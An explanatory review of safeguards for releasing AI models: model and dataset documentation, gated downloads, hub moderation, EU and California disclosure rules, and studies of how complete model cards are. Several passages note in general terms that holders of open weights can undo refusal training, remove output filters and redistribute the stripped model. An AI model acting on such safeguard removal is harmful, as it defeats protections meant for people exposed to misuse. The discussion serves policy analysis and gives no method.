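# Documentation, gated access and community moderation as safeguards for releasing AI models and datasets

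## What are the three layers, and what is each meant to stop?

Developers who publish AI models and datasets for download rely on three kinds of safeguard. They write documentation that describes what they are releasing and its limits. They can gate the download, so that users must first identify themselves, accept terms or get approval. Once the files are online, the hosting website's users and staff moderate them by reporting, labeling, restricting or removing whatever breaks the site's rules. These layers act at different moments and on different people, and much of the disagreement about how well they work depends on which people one has in mind.

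### What developers release, and where

An "artifact" is anything released from AI development that others can use. Most disputes are about a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it without asking its developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, with or without conditions. Adapters, often called LoRAs after one technique for making them, are much smaller files that change what a larger model produces, for instance by making an image generator depict a particular person. Developers also release datasets, and demos that run on a host's computers and are used through a web page. Visitors to a demo receive only its outputs, so the host can end access by switching it off, which isn't possible with a file that people have already downloaded.

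*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sorts a model's components into datasets, code and weights, and treats documentation, safeguards and licensing as attributes that any component can have. This separation is useful because a developer may describe the weights at length and leave the training data undocumented.

Most of this material reaches the public through model hubs, websites where people upload, find and download models and datasets. Hugging Face, the largest, lets users attach a page of documentation and a demo, called a Space, to what they upload. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reported that it had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications.

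Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave those figures on 3 September 2026 while announcing that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the deal was expected to close in the first half of 2027. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported the same target and said that regulators still had to clear the purchase. One obstacle is the US Justice Department, which is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

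The sale matters for safeguards because a hub's owner is ultimately responsible for its rules. Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia hardware, but he mentioned safety only as one of several things Nvidia's engineers could help improve. Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets, so if the deal goes through, Hugging Face's moderators will be judging their parent company's uploads along with everyone else's.

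### The range from closed to open

Public download is one of several ways to release a model. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023), a researcher at Hugging Face, placed generative systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 on a gradient with six levels. Later writers have mostly worked from this gradient.

| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Example |
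|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or look at outputs the developer has picked | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Obtain more of the system as time passes | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Enter prompts on the developer's own service | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Send queries from their own software, and sometimes fine-tune | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights, perhaps without the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
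| Fully open | Download every component, data and code included | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Gating has no row of its own. Solaiman treats it as a further choice that a developer can make about a hosted, API or downloadable system, and its effect differs greatly among the three. A developer can later revoke a user's access to a gated hosted service, but gating a download only controls who gets the file first, since an approved researcher can send it to a colleague. Solaiman calls gating of downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism" for this reason, and notes that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days into a staged release. Solaiman still considers gating a barrier worth having.

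Making weights publicly available differs in kind from the other steps on this range. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) uses this point to separate releases a developer can still control from those it can't. Until then, a developer can update filters, watch for abuse, cut off a user or shut the system down, but afterward none of those options exists. Anyone who has copied the weights can run them without the developer's help, and the developer gets no signal that they are running. Deleting the original page stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies.

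Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with a copy of the weights can also undo that training or delete the code that filters outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a tiered approach, mainly because release is permanent. Under this approach, developers release a model only if it meets testable safety criteria.

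A user with permission to download a model may still lack the hardware or skill to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally, even at reduced precision, takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 excluding the servers. A small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, runs on a personal computer. A well-made demo removes even the need for technical skill, which helps malicious users with no technical background as much as anyone else. A hub that offers both files and demos keeps control of the demos but not of the files once they are downloaded.

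### Who acts at each layer

The institution that releases a model or dataset also documents it, usually in a model card or dataset card published alongside the files. The card describes the artifact's purpose, origin, tests and limits. Many developers add a behavioural-use licence, which permits reuse but forbids listed uses; the RAIL licences are the best known. A card can prevent mistakes, such as using a model for a task its developers never tested, but it cannot stop someone who ignores it. A licence adds the threat of legal action, though Solaiman points out that licences are hard to enforce for downloadable systems because the licensor cannot monitor how people use them.

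Gating is a technical control that the developer switches on and the platform's software enforces. In its lightest form, the user clicks to accept terms. In managed access, the strictest form, a person or committee reviews each applicant and the intended use. Gating can keep out people who have no acceptable reason to want the model or dataset, or who don't want to give their names, and it gives the developer a list of everyone who was granted access.

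Moderation starts after upload and is done by the platform's staff and its users. The users' share (reports, public discussion, labels) is community moderation. The clearest targets are artifacts built to do harm, such as an adapter for producing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent. Hugging Face explained in a 2024 submission to the US government that its content rules apply to the model and not to each use of it. Staff can judge a file and its description but cannot see what a user generates with it at home, a limit that moderators on a social network do not have.

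Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023, combines the three layers in one policy. It rejects an "all-or-nothing" view of open release because the same artifact can do good or harm depending on context, and it asks for "more levers of control" over how people share and reuse AI systems. For documentation, the company promised to write thorough model cards for its most-downloaded models and to promote RAIL licences. Its moderation tools include a button for flagging any model, dataset, Space or discussion, and a "Not For All Audiences" tag that puts a warning in front of a page until the visitor clicks past it. The company may respond to a report by asking the owner to turn on gated access, or with other steps up to disabling access.

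The statement is a plan by the company that hosts the material, and it offers no figures on how often any control works. Its premise, that several imperfect controls are better than one, is widely shared. Solaiman wrote that no single control "can serve as a panacea", and Zhang describes the usual picture in AI risk management as stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where a threat that gets through a hole in one slice meets the next. The slices work best together when their holes are in different places. There is some reason to doubt that this is true on a hub, because the card, the gate and the moderators all belong to the same web page, and a mirror (a copy hosted elsewhere) can lack all three.

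### Availability and control

Hugging Face's fullest case that a platform can still act after a model's release is in its 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency. The NTIA had asked for comments on whether the government should restrict powerful open-weight models. Hugging Face said a well-run platform can attach warnings to a model, steer users towards safer ones, add gating, or remove a model that breaks policy. It described removal as "drastically reducing availability". It also argued that the company behind a closed model may be slower to act, because withdrawing a model from a popular commercial product costs money. Hugging Face conceded that nobody can update or remove a torrent in this way, and that a developer can see little of what happens on a user's own machine.

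According to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), developers who publish weights "give up control over and visibility into" what users do, and they cannot rescind access. A platform such as Hugging Face could take the weights down, but people who had already downloaded them could still share them by other means. The agency's example was Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI itself released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so no single host can withdraw it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that nobody can rely on prevention alone once weights are public.

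The two positions are compatible, because Hugging Face was writing about availability, or how many new people come across a model and can easily get it, while the NTIA was writing about control over copies that already exist. *AI Model Weights*, the background chapter of the NTIA's report, itself cites the code-hosting company GitHub as saying that most of what people post online stays obscure unless platforms help others find it. The agency added that large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal takedown request is more likely to succeed than it is on a laptop. Despite its doubts about control, the NTIA did not recommend restricting open weights. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and advised the government to keep watch.

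Hugging Face has an obvious interest in people seeing hubs as a safeguard. Its claim about availability is still plausible, provided the people the safeguard is meant to stop would give up once a page is removed.

### Three kinds of user

Documentation is meant for users who mean well but do not know enough. For example, an analyst might run a model on patients quite unlike those in its training data without realizing that this is a problem. A gate helps a little if it shows the analyst the terms before the download. Moderation does little here unless someone has added a warning label.

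A casual misuser wants something harmful but will not work hard for it. Solaiman and colleagues mention deepfake apps, which are simple interfaces to image generators. People, including minors, have used them to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), some of it of minors. A form that asks for a name or the removal of a demo may well deter casual misusers, but a paragraph on intended uses will deter few of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers some support for this, noting that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip safeguards from an open-weight model.

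The same passage identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the main concern. They will lie on the access form, look for a mirror copy and retrain the model if necessary. Good documentation may even help them. Solaiman rates training code and detailed technical papers as high-risk because others can repurpose them.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a similar split into a mathematical model. While a developer withholds or gates an AI model, "sophisticated adversaries" keep looking for a substitute. They might steal the weights, buy access through a middleman or use a comparable foreign release. Commey assumes a group finds a substitute at a constant rate $\lambda$ per year, so the chance that it still lacks one after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the AI model adds $q$ to the group's capability, open release adds, on average, $q e^{-\lambda t}$ to what the group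 would have had after $t$ years without it.

Commey's baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95, so after one year release has added about 39% of $q$. For ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain shared software, the rate is 0.70 and release has added about 50%. Opportunists barely look for substitutes, so their rate is close to zero and release adds nearly all of $q$.

Under these assumptions, restrictions hold back casual misusers the most and determined ones the least, and they hold back defenders too. Commey chose the rates rather than measuring them. Each of the four release policies in the model, from controlled access to minimally restricted weights, comes out best under some set of inputs, so a developer cannot use the model to decide whether to gate access. It does give reason to expect gates and removals to work mainly against casual misuse, and not to judge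 them only by their effect on determined misusers.

"Determined" could describe a patient hobbyist or a state laboratory. Zhang complains that developers routinely don't say which kind of adversary they are assuming when they test whether a model is safe to release. Zhang wants them to specify six things about the adversary in advance: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

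Determined users can also make misuse easier for casual ones. As the NTIA noted, someone who has stripped the safeguards from an open model can then distribute the result freely. After one skilled person has done this, a casual misuser needs only to find the download.

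## What does release documentation contain, and who requires it?

Most of the documents now released with models and datasets are based on two proposals from 2018, one for datasets and one for trained models. Researchers at Google and Microsoft did much of the work on both. They worried mainly that well-meaning developers would choose a dataset or model unsuited to the job and find out only after something went wrong.

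### Datasheets and model cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet for a dataset answers questions in seven groups that follow the dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Some questions cover plain facts, such as the number of records. Others concern possible harm, such as whether anyone can identify individuals from the data, whether those people consented and can withdraw consent, and whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. Under maintenance, the creator states whether old versions will stay available and how users will hear about corrections, which matters if someone later has to remove records.

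A datasheet helps a user decide whether the data fits a task. It is also meant to change what the creator does, so Gebru and colleagues want creators to read every question before collecting any data, and they oppose generating the answers automatically. They tested drafts with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them through the other sections. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. They say that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, and that a candid one may expose its publisher to legal risk, which gives publishers a reason to write less.

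The counterpart for models is the model card, a document of one or two pages that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. It has nine sections:

- model details, such as the developer, version, licence and contact address
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors that may change performance, such as groups of people, cameras or lighting
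- metrics, and why the developer chose them
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with results for each factor and for combinations of factors
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The results by group are the most important part of the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups. The card also rules out using the model to detect emotion, because the people who labelled the training photos had judged people's faces rather than their feelings. A second sample card covers two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. The first version did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the later version did much better. A card written for one version can therefore mislead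 users of the next.

A model card is meant to help someone decide whether to adopt a model for a particular purpose. It doesn't address whether the developer should release the model, because Mitchell and colleagues assume that a careful review has already found that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the risks. They concede that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and doubt that any standard format will soon prevent misleading cards. The training-data section is the easiest to leave thin, because they let developers give only basic facts about the data when the rest is proprietary, as their own card for the toxicity classifier does.

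A card is much more useful when its entries are specific. The entries below are invented examples for a model that predicts which hospital patients will be readmitted.

| Field | Vague entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Helps hospitals improve patient outcomes | Ranking adult patients for a follow-up phone call, by their risk of returning within 30 days of discharge |
| Out-of-scope use | Inappropriate or high-risk uses | Patients under 18 and maternity patients, who were absent from the training data; any decision to refuse or shorten care |
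| Test result | 78% accurate | Test on 12,400 discharges in 2025 from two hospitals that supplied no training data; 1,860 patients returned. At the default threshold, the model flagged 71% of those who returned (58% among over-80s), and 38% of its flags were correct |

Both columns describe the same model, and the vague one contains nothing false. But its 78% accuracy figure is almost useless to a hospital, because 85% of the patients in this test did not return, so a program that never flagged anyone would have been 85% accurate. From the usable entry, the hospital can work out that about three in five follow-up calls would go to patients who were not going to return, and that the model misses more of the oldest patients.

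### System cards and governance cards

Frontier laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their major releases, some more than a hundred pages long. A system card covers the model and the filters, instructions and monitoring around it. It typically reports tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, as well as testers' attempts to get past the safeguards and the measures the laboratory took in response. Customers can use it like a model card, but its main purpose is to justify a release decision the laboratory has already made, so that outsiders can judge whether it was reasonable. Much of that justification would not apply to an open-weight release, where users can remove the filters and monitoring.

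A governance card describes the project that made the artifact. The best-known example comes from BigCode, a collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow to train open models that write code. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) first explains who ran the project, how it settled disagreements and who funded it, including the $39,000 paid to crowd workers for labelling data. It then covers where the training data came from, how programmers could have their code removed, who may download each dataset, and the licence. By the time BigCode processed the data for its StarCoder model, 44 people had opted out, a figure that shows readers how much the consent procedure was used. The card can help programmers decide whether to leave their code in the dataset, and institutions decide whether they can defend using the data. Hughes and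 colleagues also hoped that other projects would copy parts of BigCode's approach.

### How a licence turns a stated limit into a contract term

Listing a use as out of scope on a model card has no legal force of its own. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed using the licence to give such restrictions legal force, and showed how a developer could turn information from a documentation sheet into licence clauses. The developer, as owner of whatever rights exist in the model, gives everyone permission to use, copy and change it as long as they avoid certain listed uses. A user who breaks this condition loses the permission, and the developer can then sue.

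Turning a warning into a prohibition also restricts careful users. The card for the invented hospital model warns that the model was not trained on data from children. A licence clause would forbid its use on children, even by a children's hospital that had retrained and retested it. Such clauses are therefore better suited to uses that are objectionable however well the model works, such as generating malware, than to gaps in testing.

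Under BigCode's OpenRAIL-M licence, as Hughes and colleagues explain, anyone who shares the model or a modified version must include the same or similar restrictions in their own agreement with the next user. They must also keep the model card, and a modified version needs a card at least as good as the original. These documentation requirements therefore apply even to people who have never dealt with BigCode. BigCode's terms for its training dataset, The Stack, also require users to update their copies to the latest usable version, so that when a programmer opts out, their code should be removed from existing copies too.

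In most cases only the licensor can enforce a licence's use restrictions. A person harmed by a forbidden use is not a party to the licence and has to rely on other law. A hub can take down a copy whose uploader has dropped the restrictions, but it does so under its own rules. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, a developer may have no claim against someone who got the file from a third party and never agreed to the licence. Breaches are also hard to detect, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) calls for better ways to track whether users comply. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examined the licences in more than 170,000 model repositories and found growing adoption of use restrictions but no single standard licence. As a result, someone who combines several models may have to follow several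 different sets of restrictions.

### Platform defaults, conference rules and company policy

The weakest requirement is a platform default. Hugging Face has built model cards into its site and offers a guidebook and a web tool for writing them. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites this integration as evidence that model cards are popular. But an uploader can publish a model with an empty card, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which analyzed 32,000 cards, found that uploaders complete some sections far more often than others.

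Conferences can require authors to answer questions about safeguards. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects without review any paper that omits its checklist, which covers matters such as research ethics and societal impact. Authors must state whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators or datasets scraped from the web. The guidelines give usage terms, access restrictions and safety filters as examples of safeguards. Authors can answer "yes", "no" or "n/a", so the rule makes them consider safeguards without obliging them to have any. It also applies only to people who submit papers, and most people who upload to a hub never do.

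Company policy can demand much more, but the company can change it. System cards began as a voluntary practice, as did the safety frameworks in which laboratories say how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. Regulators have since drawn on these promises. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) went through a draft of the EU's code measure by measure and collected the passages in companies' public documents that already matched it.

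### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. By the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation.

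Under the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a model provider has four duties. It must keep technical documentation for national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. It must give information about the model to companies that want to build it into their own products. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Of the documents describing the model, only the training summary has to be public.

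Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed. In the code's documentation form, the European Commission (2025) marks who is to receive each item. Companies building on the model get its intended uses, its acceptable-use policy and a general description of the data. Only regulators, and only on request, get details of the training process, the energy and computation used, and the provider's methods for detecting unsuitable data, including child sexual abuse material and NCII. Those detection methods would interest a hub's moderators, who have no right to see them under the code. The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* only encourages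 signatories to consider publishing what they have documented.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from documenting their models for regulators and other companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the public training summary. To qualify for the exemption, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and usage. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) interprets usage information to include at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a developer needs to integrate it. Providers who use the exemption therefore publish something close to a short model card instead of keeping a private file.

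The licence must also be free and open, and the guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require extra permission above a certain number of users. It is less clear whether behavioural-use licences qualify, because one paragraph of the guidelines says that use should be free of nearly all restrictions, while a later one accepts specific safety terms if they are proportionate and address significant risks to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A short list of prohibited dangerous uses could meet those conditions, but a long list of uses the provider disapproves of might not. The guidelines also allow a provider to verify users before download if it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. However, if the provider collects personal data for anything beyond the model's security, the Commission treats this like charging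 a price, and the provider loses the exemption. A developer who uses a gated model's sign-up form to gather marketing contacts would run that risk.

No exemption applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Under the code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the provider explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. Only national security law can justify redactions. A provider acting in good faith may submit an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to complete the report. Providers publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive material from the summary, along with anything that would weaken their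 safeguards.

### California's SB 53

California's law is narrower in scope but requires more of the documentation to be public. According to The National Law Review, it covers "frontier developers", who have trained or started training a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the publication duties and makes no exception for open-weight models.

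Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. The report must give the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Only large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card or model card that contains the required information counts as the report. Large developers must also publish their safety framework and follow it. They can still weaken the framework, but they must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days.

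Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Developers also report critical safety incidents to the office, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised annual reports on these incidents, as the law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, and keep the full text for five years. The Legislature's analysis also mentions a separate state law that requires developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data.

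| Who must document | What the public sees | What goes only to regulators |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | Summary of training content | Training process, computation, energy and data screening, on request |
| EU: exempt open-source model | Training summary, weights, architecture and usage information | No standing file |
| EU: model with systemic risk | Training summary; summary of the Model Report where necessary | Full Model Report and serious-incident reports, plus the technical file on request |
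| California: frontier developer | Seven-entry transparency report | Reports of critical safety incidents |
| California: large frontier developer | The same, plus safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The same, plus summaries of risks from internal use |

### Enforcement and coverage

The accuracy of a voluntary model card depends on its author's integrity, but SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Fisher Phillips puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation. In the EU, the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent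 its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Most of what people upload to a hub falls outside both laws. Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, and the Commission's indicative threshold is more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training an adapter takes a tiny fraction of that. Neither Article 53 nor SB 53 requires a datasheet from someone who publishes a dataset without a model. For these uploads, the only prompt for documentation is the blank card the platform provides, unless the original model's licence requires more.

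## How complete is documentation, and does it change behaviour?

Uploaders often leave that card blank or nearly blank. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang and colleagues found that only 32,111 (43%) of the 74,970 models hosted on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 had a card. However, those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

### What uploaders fill in and what they skip

Liang and colleagues searched each card for keywords to see which sections it had. They found that 74.3% of the cards described the training, but only 17.4% discussed limitations and 15.4% reported an evaluation. The existing sections often lacked the details that matter most for safety. Only 8.1% of the sections on intended use named a use the developer advised against. Evaluations tended to give one score for the whole test set, without the results by group that were central to Mitchell and colleagues' proposal.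 Newer cards were also less likely than older ones to discuss limitations.

Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, looked at the same site in June 2024. They started with 700,072 repositories and kept the 456,545 whose models were ready to use. Of these, 15.9% reported an evaluation and 2.2% documented risks or limitations. About one in a thousand covered evaluation, risks and carbon emissions. Before counting, they deleted placeholder text such as "More information needed", which some software libraries automatically add to new cards.

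Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reported far higher figures for 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% gave evaluation metrics, about 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. The researchers rated each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and many of the safety entries were mere mentions. The cards were also hard to compare because they used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model.

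| Sample | Evaluation | Limitations or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues: all 32,111 cards, 2022 | 15.4% | 17.4% |
| The 100 most-downloaded of those cards | 47.0% | 39.0% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues: 456,545 usable models, 2024 | 15.9% | 2.2% |
| The 7,092 of those with known size and training data | 23.2% | 7.9% |
| Mamirov and colleagues: 100 selected cards, 2025 | Over 90% | About 65% (safety evaluation) |

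Most of the disagreement comes from which models each team counted. In the 2022 data alone, a limitations section appeared in 39% of the 100 most-downloaded cards, 17.4% of all cards, and about 7.5% of all models when those without a card are included. Many popular models come out of academic research, so the uploader often had a paper to draw on; 67% of the top 100 cards had a citation section, against 14.4% of all cards. A sample of all models consists mostly of uploads by individuals, who uploaded 88% of the usable models in 2024. Mamirov and colleagues chose their 100 cards to cover a range of model types, sizes and uses, which probably favoured better-known models.

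Counting methods explain some of the remaining difference. When Chakraborti and colleagues compared the share of cards with risk sections in both studies, their figure was still far lower than Liang and colleagues', because they had removed placeholder text. One standard placeholder says that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model" without naming any, but a keyword search could easily count it as a limitations section.

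In contrast, reporting of evaluation seems to have increased, from about 6.6% of all models in 2022 to 15.9% of usable ones in 2024. Automation may be part of the reason. In 2022, model-building tools generated about 85% of the few sections on environmental impact. Software can automatically record a test score or estimate emissions, but it can't identify which patients or dialects the developer left out of the training data.

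The relevant figure depends on the reader. An analyst choosing among well-known models will usually find a model card, with a fair chance that it lists some limitations, but a moderator judging an obscure upload will probably find nothing about risk.

A documentation section can also be present but contain little information. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) checked 132 model documents against 22 yes-or-no questions. Fifty were cards for heavily downloaded models on Hugging Face, 28 came from companies, and the rest came from GitHub, including 30 that made no claim to be model cards. Of the 132 documents, 32% described when not to use the model and 35% raised an ethical issue. Fewer than 10% explained how the developer had dealt with such an issue, and fewer than 10% included measurements to support the discussion.

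Only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards discussed ethics or bias. Hugging Face labels every such page a model card, but overall these cards held about as much information as GitHub pages not presented as model cards, so the label alone seems to have little effect on how much developers document. Company cards, and GitHub cards whose developers had chosen the format themselves, covered more.

Good model cards do exist. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people, bags and faces in images, warns that the model may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, in dim light, or when something hides more than 20% of the object. By contrast, the card for a Dutch language model gave little information about suitable inputs beyond the language, and didn't specify whether the model suited news, reviews or social media posts.

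### What the largest developers disclose

Large companies have the staff to document their models, so gaps are more likely to be deliberate. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average was 40.69, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computation, and the use and effects of their models after release. Most published many test results, but none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, an overlap that can make a model look better than it is.

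The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The last two averages are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators in 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. However, the scores of several companies included in both years also fell, Meta's by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computation, energy use and emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

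The 2024 rise is some evidence that asking companies for information leads them to disclose more. That year the index team asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. In 2025 the team had to gather the information itself for six of the 13 companies. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, but they may already have been more willing to disclose.

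Companies that publish a model's weights do not always disclose much else about it. IBM and AI21 Labs, which both released open models, averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, averaged 30.

A company's rank also depends heavily on which questions are asked. Mamirov and colleagues built an automated scorer in which three language models judge, by majority vote, whether a company's public documents cover each topic. It gave xAI about 80%, among the highest scores. The scorer allots 45% of its marks to safety evaluations and critical risks such as help with cyberattacks, while a third of the index's indicators cover data, computation and other inputs. A company can publish a thorough account of its safety tests and still tell outsiders almost nothing about its training data. The automated scorer costs under $3 for 50 models, but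 it rewards a detailed account whether or not the account is true.

### Do developers who test their models also admit risks?

Chakraborti and colleagues examined this using logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each factor while holding the others fixed. They included the 7,092 models for which they knew both the size and the training data. (Their abstract gives 7,902, apparently with two digits swapped.) Models that reported an evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of documenting risks as otherwise similar models that didn't. If a model without a reported evaluation had a 5% chance of documenting risks, a similar model with one would have about a 12% chance.

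This probably reflects careful developers filling in more of the card, and doesn't show that testing makes them more candid. Reporting carbon emissions was associated with almost nine times the odds of documenting risks, even though measuring emissions doesn't reveal bias. The model's subject made no clear difference to whether developers documented risks, even for medical and financial models.

Competition may discourage developers from documenting risks. Of the 7,092 models, 789 had taken part in Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by their average score on six tests. Developers documented risks for only 8.7% of these, and the odds that they did so were 53% lower for each standard deviation of extra accuracy. Chakraborti and colleagues take this as a sign that chasing a high rank can weaken accountability. That is a reasonable suspicion, but it rests on only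 about 69 models with any documented risks, and they did not judge whether that documentation was adequate. The comparison also doesn't show that any developer became less candid after joining the leaderboard.

### Adding cards to 42 popular models

All these figures describe what developers write. Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to find out whether better cards change what users do. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 models, averaging 597 words and taking about 40 minutes each. The models ranked among the 5,000 most downloaded, dated from 2021 or 2022, and started with no card or one of at most 100 words. For comparison, the team randomly selected 92 other models that met the same conditions.

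The team posted the new cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. It compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, dividing each model's downloads by its own earlier average so that the most popular models didn't swamp the others. If $T$ is the average for models with new cards and $C$ the average for the comparison models, the estimated effect is

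$$(T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general rise in traffic.

In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change.

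Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the data for the comparison models cover the same holiday. The experiment is weak evidence that good cards attract users, and Liang and colleagues call for larger trials.

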